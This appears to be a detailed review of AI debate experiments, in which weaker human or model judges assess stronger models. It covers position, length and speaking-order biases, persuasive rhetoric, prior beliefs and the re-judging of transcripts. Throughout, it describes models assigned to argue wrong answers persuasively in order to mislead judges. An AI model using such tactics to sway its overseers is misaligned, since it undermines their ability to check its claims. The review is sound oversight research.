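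In a more recent experiment, Carro and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, answer questions about scientific and technological developments before and after hearing from Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers had not given the judge an opinion beforehand, a lone consultant lowered its accuracy from 84% to 77%. With the consultant right half the time, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.23. Debate also lowered the judge's accuracy, from 85% to 79%, though this drop was just short of statistical significance. The advantage of debate over consultancy was about two points, well within chance. Most of the loss can't have come from deference to a lone speaker, because a similar loss occurred with two speakers.

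Some judges may not respond to the merits of a lone advisor's case. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, the judge was as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones.

### Swapping the answers

A debate judge can't accept both speakers, but may still favour an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues tested for this position bias by giving model judges each debate twice, the second time with answers A and B and their debaters swapped. A judge who weighs only the arguments should choose the same answer both times.

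Swapping the answers could change a model judge's accuracy dramatically. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias. GPT-4-Turbo and the human judges were less affected, although the humans were more biased when they had no transcript. GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without chatbot training, was so biased that it always predicted A.

The researchers expected a judge that changed its verdict after the swap to be unsure. They measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B. On average, it was less confident when the swap reversed its verdict, but in a quarter of these cases it was more than 98% confident in both verdicts. Discarding the judge's uncertain verdicts would therefore not remove the bias.

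Judging every debate in both orders and averaging the results is the usual remedy. It makes the comparison fair to both answers, but it doesn't restore the accuracy that the bias costs. Suppose that swapping reverses the verdict on a share *f* of the transcripts. On those transcripts the judge is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50%. If it is right on a share *r* of the others, its overall score is

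½ × *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*.

The deference formula also applies here, with *p* at 50%. A judge who decides by position in a fifth of debates loses as much accuracy as one who defers to a fifth of consultants. For example, if *r* is 85% and *f* is 20%, the judge scores 78%.

Position bias also affects consultancy, because the judge still chooses between answers A and B. If *f* is the same in both protocols, the measured advantage of debate shrinks by that fraction. With *f* at 20%, a judge who would otherwise score 85% after debate and 65% after consultancy would score 78% and 62%, so the advantage falls from 20 points to 16. If the bias is stronger in debate, where the arguments change places along with the answers, the advantage falls further.

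Kenton and colleagues report that using both orders of the answers had little effect on their judges' accuracy, but the judges could still have had a position bias. If the correct answer is A about as often as it is B, a biased judge's average accuracy is roughly the same with one order as with both. Using both orders is mainly useful for counting how many verdicts depended on position.

### The second speaker's advantage

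Speaking first is different from appearing first on the page. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round's arguments without seeing what the other is writing. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying. The second speaker therefore gets one more chance to attack, and nobody answers its final argument.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats using 145 questions with no agreed correct answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another over three rounds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In the sequential format, each pair of models debated 290 times, and each model opened half of the debates.

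If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about 145 of each pair's 290 debates, and chance alone would rarely take the number outside 128 to 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates. This may have left little room for an order effect, because a model that wins whether it speaks first or second pushes the second speaker's share towards half.

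The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the first speaker also chose its side. Before each sequential debate, the researchers gave the opening model a made-up description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own opinion. A model that favoured doing one's duty might be told that the judge believed in vigilante justice. The models often switched sides to suit this imaginary judge. The real judge never saw the description and was told to be objective.

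The second speaker then had to defend the other side, which was often the one the first speaker had originally preferred. That side may have been easier to win with. In the simultaneous debates, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion. The judge also tended to choose the same side of a question whoever was arguing, in 86% of its verdicts in sequential debates and 84% in simultaneous ones. So the second speaker may have won partly because it spoke last and partly because it was left with the more popular answer.

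Another result from the same experiment supports this suspicion. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' opinions, it rated the ones models had written against their own opinions as clearer and more relevant. But these arguments did worse in the debates, when they should have done better if the quality of the writing had decided the outcome. A judge who already leaned towards one side would produce both results.

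The judge was less consistent in consultancy than in debate, choosing the same side in 78% of its verdicts on a question. A lone speaker apparently influenced it more than two opponents did, as one would expect if the judge tended somewhat to defer. But because the questions had no correct answers, Carro and colleagues could not measure the judge's accuracy or the debate advantage in this experiment.

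A preference for the second speaker can harm only debate, since consultancy has no opposing speaker. When this preference decides the verdict, the correct debater wins only if it speaks second, so the debate score moves towards 50% and debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks. Experimenters can't remove the effect by swapping the order of the arguments, because the second speaker's replies make no sense before the statements they answer. They can let each model open half the debates, which makes a contest between models fairer but doesn't make the judge more accurate.

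With simultaneous turns, neither debater gets an extra attack or an unanswered reply. Only the order of the arguments on the page remains, and the experimenter can swap that. Khan and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues in their 2026 experiment all used simultaneous turns, so a preference for the last word can't have lowered their debate scores.

People may not share Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This gap could reflect an advantage for the first speaker or a difference between the stories, because the experiment used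 only four stories and kept the same speaking order in every debate about a given story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the stories, and those two may have been easier to solve. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of speaking order from that of the story.

### Longer arguments

Model judges also tend to prefer longer arguments. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in which they told copies of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. A debater's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose with the length of its arguments. The researchers had run into this problem earlier, when they tried to improve the debaters by asking them to revise their arguments in response to criticism. Revision raised the win rate but also made the arguments longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether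 the arguments had improved.

They responded by asking debaters for about 100 words per argument and rejecting anything shorter than about 70 words or longer than 150. A preference for length then does limited harm in debate, because the two sides write similar amounts and the judge can't favour both.

In consultancy, all the advisor's words support the same answer. Giving consultants twice the debaters' word limit equalizes the total amount the judge can read, but not the length of the case for each answer. Over three rounds, a debate contains up to 450 words for each answer, while a consultancy can contain 900 for one and none for the other. If a judge treats length as a sign of truth, it will accept more consultants' answers, whether right or wrong, and its preference for length will look like deference to the consultant.

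Khan and colleagues did not measure how much the word limits contribute to the debate advantage. An experiment could test this by giving judges consultancies of 450 and 900 words with the same quotations and comparing the judges' accuracy. If the longer consultancies lowered accuracy with incorrect consultants more than they raised it with correct ones, the word limits would account for part of the advantage.

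The opposite worry, that debate wins because its transcripts are longer, has less support. In most of their early trials with human judges, the researchers didn't match the total length of the two protocols. They began doing so in the sixth trial to test this explanation, and debate still beat consultancy, as it did in every trial that included both protocols. Judges' accuracy in debates with finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%.

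The evidence that longer arguments sway human judges is suggestive at best. When Liu and colleagues lengthened one side's case in some of their detective debates, verdicts moved towards that side by 11 percentage points. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), even before they corrected for testing several effects. The longer case also included another reason with supporting facts, so some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to a better argument.

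### Confident judges and confident speakers

Researchers have measured judges' overconfidence under both debate and consultancy, but they have not measured how confident speakers sound under both. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that the human judges had seen and compared its confidence with its accuracy. The model was overconfident in every protocol, especially consultancy. Human judges in debate were underconfident.

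This matters if a developer plans to keep only the verdicts that a judge is sure of. When humans judged finished debates, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Even the model judge's most confident consultancy verdicts were not especially accurate. Debate beat consultancy whatever share of the verdicts the researchers kept, so its advantage did not come only from questions on which the judge was guessing.

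None of this shows whether judges believe a speaker because it sounds confident. The detective experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest. They rewrote one side's arguments using unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies, greater length or repeated returns to a fact from the opening. They altered each side's arguments in half of these debates, so they could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. Taken together, the changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002).

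Jargon is the closest of the four to a confident tone, since it was meant to make ordinary evidence sound rigorous and professional. It moved verdicts by 7.2 points, but too few people judged those debates to rule out chance. Even a clear result for jargon would not have answered the question about confidence, because a speaker can sound confident without jargon or hesitant while using it.

The experiment probably overstates what such rhetoric would achieve in a real debate. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent couldn't object to the fallacy or translate the jargon. They also kept only debates in which the rewriting moved at least one of six language models towards the altered side and none away from it. A live opponent might well have helped the judges, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it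 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This is only a correlation, though, and those participants may have been better judges to begin with.

The judges' written explanations also support this. Participants who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Judges who can assess some of the facts independently presumably rely less on tone, so tone may matter more in the hidden-text setting.

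Some indirect evidence also suggests that a lack of confidence helps the judge. Khan and colleagues noticed that models arguing for a wrong answer would often concede. They rewrote the speakers' instructions to reduce this, and their choice of tempting wrong answers also helped. A consultant that concedes tells the judge the correct answer, so the judge loses this information when consultants concede less. The loss is smaller in debate, because the opponent still has every reason to point out errors. More determined speakers could therefore widen debate's advantage by lowering the consultancy score, even if judges paid no attention to tone.

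None of these experiments isolates how an advisor's confidence affects debate's advantage over consultancy. Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition, and Khan and colleagues did not vary the speakers' tone. To measure this effect, an experimenter could take finished debate and consultancy transcripts, rewrite the speakers' arguments to sound more or less certain without changing the quotations, and give both versions to the same judge.

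The consultancy score depends only on the gap between how often the judge accepts correct consultants and how often it accepts incorrect ones, so a confident tone would lower the score only if it helped incorrect consultants more. In debate, the effect would largely cancel if both speakers sounded equally sure, but a confident liar could still beat a hesitant truth-teller. Swapping the answers, using simultaneous turns or limiting words wouldn't prevent that, because the tone stays with the speaker.

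## Does the judge's earlier opinion of the question change the result?

The judges in the QuALITY experiments began with almost no opinion, because they hadn't read the stories. People who consult an AI system about vaccines or nuclear fusion often have one. A judge with an earlier opinion may score well after a poor debate if that opinion is right, or badly after a good debate if it is wrong. Some researchers therefore ask the judge for an answer both before and after the arguments, so that they can count the right answers the judge abandoned and the wrong ones it corrected.

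Suppose a share *q* of the judges are right at the start. Of these, a share *k* keep the right answer, and of the others, a share *r* switch to it. The final score is

*q* × *k* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

If judges keep 90% of their correct answers (*k*) and correct 35% of their wrong ones (*r*), those who start at 40% accuracy finish at 57%, a gain of 17 points. Judges who start at 60% gain only 8 points, and judges who start at 85% lose 3. The same protocol can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how often the judges' initial opinions were right, even when *k* and *r* stay the same.

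Unequal starting points can also distort a comparison of protocols. If debate judges start at 40% and consultancy judges at 60%, debate has more room to gain, while consultancy has a head start on the final score.

### Ten topics that few people know well

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. The researchers used this choice to group participants by whether their general belief was true or false. Where one group was too large, the researchers randomly dropped some of its responses.

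Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. Either the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, or it paid for exploratory research and concluded that the idea wasn't viable. Someone who has never heard of Concorde will probably prefer the second. The general belief influenced the specific answer but didn't fully determine it, and the two matched 67% of the time.

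Participants answered the specific question again after three rounds of debate or consultancy in which Claude Opus 4.5 was the speaker. The model had no source text to quote, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. Each argument could be about 100 words long, so a debate could contain twice as much argument as a consultancy.

The experiments collected one decision from each of 507 people, but only 172 of them were in the two groups that matter most for measuring the debate advantage.

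| Protocol and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests), while the small decline after consultancy was not (p = 1.0). Consultancy still raised average confidence more than debate did (from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68).

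### One significant change and one non-significant change

These two p-values don't establish that debate did better than consultancy, because each compares a group with its own earlier answers. A non-significant result is compatible with no change, but it may also be compatible with a sizeable one. With 80 people, the 95% confidence interval for the change after consultancy runs from roughly −17 to +12 points. For debate, it runs from about +7 to +26. Both intervals include a 10-point gain, so consultancy could have helped at least as much as debate.

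Showing that debate and consultancy differ requires testing the change under one against the change under the other. Carro and colleagues directly compare two versions of debate, but they do not report a direct comparison of debate with consultancy for human judges. In a rough comparison from the published counts, the two changes differ by 19 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 36 (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests). The final scores differ by only 9 points, which chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.24).

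The two comparisons disagree because the debate group started 10 points lower. Most of that gap came from the people with a false general belief, who began at 20% in debate and 37.5% in consultancy. Neither group had read any arguments yet, so the gap must come from differences in the people or in the questions they happened to get.

The debate group's starting score was also below the 50% expected from guessing. Some people who guess wrong the first time will guess right the second time without learning anything, so an unusually low starting score would probably have risen somewhat anyway.

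Two other groups read a debate and answered again on their own before joining group discussions. The 127 people who would go on to talk with other people rose from 52% to 63%, and the 105 who would talk with AI models rose from 50% to 54%. Neither gain was significant after correction. The headline gain of 16 points was the largest of the three and came from the group that started lowest.

The three groups combined have 324 people, who rose from 48% to 59%. This is a fairer match for the consultancy group, which started at 51%, and puts the debate advantage at about 10 points. The margin of error is still wide because the consultancy group had only 80 people.

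Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. If the debate about American policy had convinced them that supersonic airliners existed, they should have done better on a question about a crash involving one. They scored 58% on the new question and 51% on the original, but 58% was not significantly better than guessing. It remains uncertain whether debate changed people's general beliefs.

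### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people with stronger opinions. They screened 650 candidates and recruited 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite reference sources, and the judges could question it.

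Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Here the researchers did compare the protocols directly, and debate's ten-point advantage was significant (p < 0.01). The starting scores were within two points of each other, so this comparison is cleaner than the one by Carro and colleagues. But each participant judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less information than sessions with 896 different people would.

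The published figures from both experiments also show how often judges kept a right answer or corrected a wrong one. For the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the calculation below covers the judges with mainstream views.

| Experiment and protocol | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate (92 people) | 89% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 56% | 41% |
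| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 87% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 64% | 42% |

Human judges corrected their initial mistakes about as often in consultancy as in debate. They abandoned right answers less often in debate, so the opponent seems to have been useful mainly for keeping judges who were already right from being persuaded by false arguments.

The effect of an incorrect consultant also depended on the judge's views. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, judges with mainstream views gave up their answer 60% of the time and sceptical judges did so 39% of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges adopted the consultant's answer in 60% of all the sessions in which it disagreed with them, which seems to conflict with their claim that disagreement with a judge's initial belief often triggers resistance.

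Deference could account for the whole ten-point advantage. Judges were right in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. Under the simple model of deference, judges went along with the consultant 47% of the time and would have been right 70% of the time without deferring, which matches their accuracy after debate. However, some of this apparent deference may again be a reasonable response to one-sided evidence.

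### Did debate help one belief group more?

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 points for sceptics. Only the larger difference was significant, but that doesn't show that debate's advantage depends on the judge's beliefs. Rahman and colleagues tested for that dependence directly, and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

The labels also mean something different from those used by Carro and colleagues, whose experiment involved false beliefs that made people much less accurate on the specific questions. In this experiment, sceptical judges were initially right about 61% of the time, and judges with mainstream views about 64%. A sceptic about vaccines can still know that a surgical mask works better than a cloth one. The experiment therefore tests whether a person's general outlook affects their response to a protocol, and provides little evidence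 on whether debate overcomes a mistaken outlook.

A judge's confidence may matter more than their outlook. Among judges who began with the right answer but less than 40% confidence in it, 41% abandoned it after consultancy and 12% after debate. Among those who began with the right answer and more than 70% confidence, the figures were 27% and 13%. Debate's advantage in preserving right answers was therefore larger among the unsure judges. Debate had no clear advantage in correcting judges who were confidently wrong. Consultancy corrected 42% of them and debate corrected 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

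### Opinions about the advisor

A judge can also have an opinion about the advisor. Participants whom Recchia and colleagues told that a model was usually right deferred to it heavily, but they still responded to the quality of its answers. Talking with the model multiplied the odds they assigned to its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right, and by 2.2 even when it was wrong.

In a second experiment, 106 hired freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and stated a final probability. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to check. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19), while GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

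Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias could explain this, since people who have just read an answer may look for evidence that supports it. But the questions that mislead GPT-4 may also have misleading sources online. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a large group that did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer.

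These experiments can't measure the debate advantage because both compare open consultancy, in which the model gives its own answer, with open consultancy plus extra help. But they show why researchers need to know what judges believed beforehand.

Recchia and colleagues made the same point by reanalysing data from a 2022 study in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy can raise the combined score even if no one catches an error by questioning the chatbot.

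### Models that already knew the answers

Most of the AI models that judged Carro and colleagues' debates could already answer most of the questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068), as already described. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. Only Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies, so GPT-5.2's improvement doesn't show whether debate would have beaten consultancy for that judge.

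People improved after debate and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, but much of that difference comes from their starting accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 90% of its right answers, almost exactly the same share as the people in the main debate group. It corrected 18% of its wrong answers, compared with 35% for people. A judge who started at 85% accuracy and kept and corrected answers at the human rates would also have declined, to about 82%.

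GPT-5.2 kept 99% of its right answers and corrected 43% of its wrong ones, both higher rates than people's. These rates depend partly on which questions a judge gets wrong, and the few that a knowledgeable model gets wrong may be unusually hard to correct. Still, the results cast doubt on a general rule that debate corrects people but not models.

### Giving a model a false belief

A judge that is right 85% of the time has few mistakes to correct, so Carro and colleagues also induced beliefs in the models. They did this mainly by telling the judge that it held a certain belief about the topic and should respond from that perspective. The belief was true in half the runs and false in the other half. Before the final verdict, they also told the judge to rely only on this belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge. It could change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

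With these instructions, debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was supposed to hold. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one. Across both beliefs, the judge's accuracy averaged 51% after debate and 48% after consultancy, a difference that was not significant.

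A judge playing a role can always find an argument for its side in a debate, but in half the consultancies it reads only an argument for the other side. The wording of the instructions may also have contributed. The debate instructions repeated the judge's earlier answer and required the judge to take it into account, while the consultancy instructions referred only to the judge's general belief. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because judges in the group experiments also moved towards their assigned beliefs after debate, and their instructions did not repeat the earlier answer.

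The results differed for other models. When assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% after debate, and GPT-4o improved from 18% to 27%. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, although debate had helped it when it had no assigned belief.

The researchers also tried altering the internal activity of three small open-source models. They recorded each model's activity while it answered questions in a role, such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying, and compared this with its activity as an ordinary assistant. They then kept its activity from dropping below a set level in the direction of that role. On its own, this worked poorly, with answers matching the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the simple instruction. In one model, Gemma, even the roles meant to produce true beliefs lowered accuracy, which suggests that the method had damaged the model's knowledge.

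A belief assigned to a model by instruction is a poor imitation of a human belief. A person who thinks no supersonic airliner ever flew can learn about Concorde from the debate, but a model instructed to believe this probably already has that information and is being told to ignore it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may reflect conflicting instructions rather than changes of belief. After debate, people became more confident, whereas confidence fell in every group of proprietary models with an assigned belief, even when accuracy improved.

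Rahman and colleagues tried a richer imitation by giving GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 views and other characteristics of their human participants. When the debaters also had these profiles, GPT-4o scored 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people it was imitating and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. The profiles didn't increase its agreement with the human judges after debate, which was 66% with a profile and 68% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 78% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. After consultancy, the profiles raised agreement from 52% to 65%, so they may capture something about how people respond to a single advisor.

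## What happens when the same transcripts are judged again with another model or prompt?

In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped the human judges but not Claude Sonnet 4. The human and AI judges differed in knowledge, starting accuracy and instructions, and any of these could explain that difference in results.

Re-judging avoids most of this problem because the answers and speeches stay fixed and only the judge model or its instructions change. Both judges decide the same questions, so neither gets an easier set. The experimenter can also see whether the debate score or the consultancy score changed.

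Judging transcripts again works best when the original judge took no part in the conversation. If the original judge questioned the speakers, those questions, good or bad, shaped the transcript that the new judge reads. Elasky and colleagues left judge questions out of their experiments after finding in a pilot that they had no significant effect on accuracy. Their replacement judges could therefore read exactly what the original judges had read.

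### A critic that is free to agree

In the proposer-critic debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, one copy of a model writes a solution to a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads it and says whether it thinks the solution is correct. Both then write two rounds of speeches, simultaneously in each round, and neither may change position. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, then decides whether the solution is correct and whether the critic assessed it correctly. Both speakers can therefore win, and a critic that objects to a correct solution loses.

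The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and nobody responds. The researchers used the same solutions in both protocols wherever they could. They also ran two shorter versions. In the no-transcript baseline, the judge sees only the solution. In the other, it sees the solution and the critic's initial assessment, but no speeches.

The tasks came from two visible-problem datasets. CodeContests+ contains competitive programming problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. ARC-AGI-2 contains puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and must apply it to a new grid with every cell correct. The researchers left out mathematics because in their pilot debates, correct final numbers often came from reasoning that no one had justified. A judge who noticed the gap and rejected the answer would be marked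 wrong.

They tested five pairings of a stronger speaker with a weaker judge. The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and the debate advantage in points of macro-F1 (one point is 0.01). In the model names, B means billions of parameters, a rough measure of size.

| Task | Speakers (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Debate advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
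| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy with three of the pairings. The researchers detected no difference with the other two, but they calculated that they could easily have missed an advantage smaller than about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for the small Qwen judge.

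Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the first pairing, the published counts imply that the judge accepted about 95% of correct solutions under both protocols, but about 61% of wrong ones after consultancy and 33% after debate.

On the puzzles, hearing from a lone advocate made judges less likely to reject correct grids but more likely to accept wrong ones. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the proposed grid, it wrongly rejected it in 10.8% of all cases and wrongly accepted it in 13.3%. After consultancy, wrong rejections fell to 0.8%, presumably because the explanation helped the judge recognize a correct rule, but wrong acceptances rose to 18.3%. After debate, wrong rejections fell to zero and wrong acceptances to 8.3%. Claude Opus 4.5's error rates changed in a similar way, except that it still accepted more wrong grids after debate (18.5%) than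 when it saw only the grid (16.0%).

### One set of transcripts, four judges

Elasky and colleagues then re-judged the debates and consultancies from the first pairing with a different judge model, a simpler prompt, or both. The original judge model was Qwen3.5-35B, and the new one was Qwen3.5-122B, which had also written the speeches. Including the original, this gave four judges, all deciding the same 973 to 976 programming problems.

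| What the judge read | 35B, original prompt | 35B, simpler prompt | 122B, original prompt | 122B, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and critic's assessment | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Debate advantage | 0.140 (p < 0.001) | 0.073 (p < 0.001) | 0.033 (p = 0.008) | 0.019 (p = 0.121) |

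(The advantages sometimes differ by 0.001 from the scores above them because of rounding.)

The debate score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847, while the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.820. From the first column to the last, the debate advantage fell by 0.121, or about 86% of its original size, nearly all because the judging of consultancies improved.

Switching from the 35B judge to the 122B judge reduced the advantage by 0.107 with the original prompt and by 0.054 with the simpler one. Simplifying the prompt reduced it by 0.067 with the 35B judge and by 0.014 with the 122B judge. If the two changes had worked independently, together they would have reduced the advantage by 0.174, which is more than the whole advantage. They reduced it by 0.121, so their effects overlap by 0.053. Both changes apparently fix some of the same mistakes, which leaves the simpler prompt little to correct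 when the larger model judges. Splitting the overlap evenly attributes about 0.08 of the reduction to the model and about 0.04 to the prompt. This division is approximate because the researchers give no margin of error for the overlap.

The 35B judge scored 0.661 when it saw the solution alone and 0.692 when it also read the consultant's speeches. If its mistakes had come from trusting the consultant too much, the speeches should have lowered its score. In all four columns, consultancy scored between 0.004 and 0.032 above the solution-only baseline, and the baseline itself rose from 0.661 to as much as 0.801. The judge effect in this experiment therefore has little to do with deference to a lone speaker, because the weaker judge was bad at assessing code even when no one was defending it.

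With both changes, debate's advantage was 0.019, which is not significantly different from zero. The 95% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.044, so the data are still compatible with an advantage of 4 points. The critic was still useful, since adding its assessment to the bare solution raised the score by 0.057 (p < 0.001) with the same judge and prompt. The gap between the full protocols narrowed because the consultant's speeches had also become somewhat useful.

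The two right-hand columns also use the same model as judge and speaker, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the speakers. Comparing the two prompts with the 35B model tells us more about weak judges. Changing the prompt removed about half the advantage without changing the judge's ability, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as a more reliable estimate for this pairing than 14.0.

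### Why the debate score stayed put

When a debate score hardly depends on the judge, the critic may be pointing to the flaw so clearly that any of the four judges can confirm it, which would count in favour of debate. But the judges may also simply be adopting the critic's assessment.

The published counts make the second possibility hard to dismiss. By those counts, the critic's assessments would have a macro-F1 of about 0.86 if scored as verdicts. Any judge that always copied the critic would get that same score, regardless of its size or instructions, and the four judges scored between 0.83 and 0.85. Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's in all three pairings where debate helped, and they describe the judges as importing the critic's signal.

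A judge can copy the critic's answer without harm as long as the critic is honest and more accurate than the judge. In these debates the critic could choose its position and was rewarded for choosing correctly, so it was usually right. The debate score might not stay as stable in debates with assigned sides, where the judge can't agree with both speakers. An experimenter could test this by replacing some critics with dishonest ones and then having a different judge score the transcripts again.

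The critic also shares its base model with the larger judge, but it outscored that judge working alone, by about 0.86 to 0.80, perhaps because the researchers worded the critic's instructions differently. In most uses of debate, the critic would also be the more capable model, so a judge upgrade that stopped short of the critic's level might leave a larger advantage than 0.033. The researchers tried to repeat the test on the small Qwen pairing, replacing Qwen3-4B with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, but the new judge got stuck repeating itself so often that they did not report its scores. The evidence on changing the judge model with the transcripts fixed comes from one successful swap, within one family of models.

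### What the removed instructions told the judge

The simpler prompt left out four clauses. In the original, they told the judge

- to trace at least one example input through the code before deciding;
- to treat the proposer's defence of its own code as potentially biased;
- to call a solution incorrect only after finding a specific input that makes it fail; and
- to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

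All four seem sensible. The researchers became suspicious of them after reading debates in which the proposer and critic both rightly called a solution correct and the judge overruled them. In one, about a problem called Two Teams, the solution passed all ten tests. The judge claimed the code would corrupt the data by writing to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last element. But the line above allows the write only when the position is not −1. The judge then worked through an example twice and got two different outputs, neither of which the program produces.

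Elasky and colleagues conclude that the instructions encouraged the 35B judge to invent faults. They suggest that this lowered the consultancy score in particular, because the judge was told to distrust the only speaker it heard and to build its own case. A critic can give the judge a reason to stop looking for faults by agreeing with a correct solution, or a specific claim to examine by disagreeing. A lone proposer can do neither, since the prompt describes its defence as biased. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, likewise say that the original prompt caused many more false negatives without a matching drop in false positives.

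The mechanism is plausible, and Two Teams is an example of it, but it doesn't fit the error counts published for the original prompt well. After consultancy, the 35B judge wrongly rejected a correct solution in only 3.5% of cases and wrongly accepted an incorrect one in 16.0%. Eliminating every wrong rejection would have raised its macro-F1 from 0.69 to about 0.73, short of the 0.774 it reached with the simpler prompt. If wrong rejections stayed the same, reaching 0.774 would have required wrong acceptances to fall from 16% to about 12%. So the original prompt probably lowered the judge's score at least partly by making the judge too lenient.

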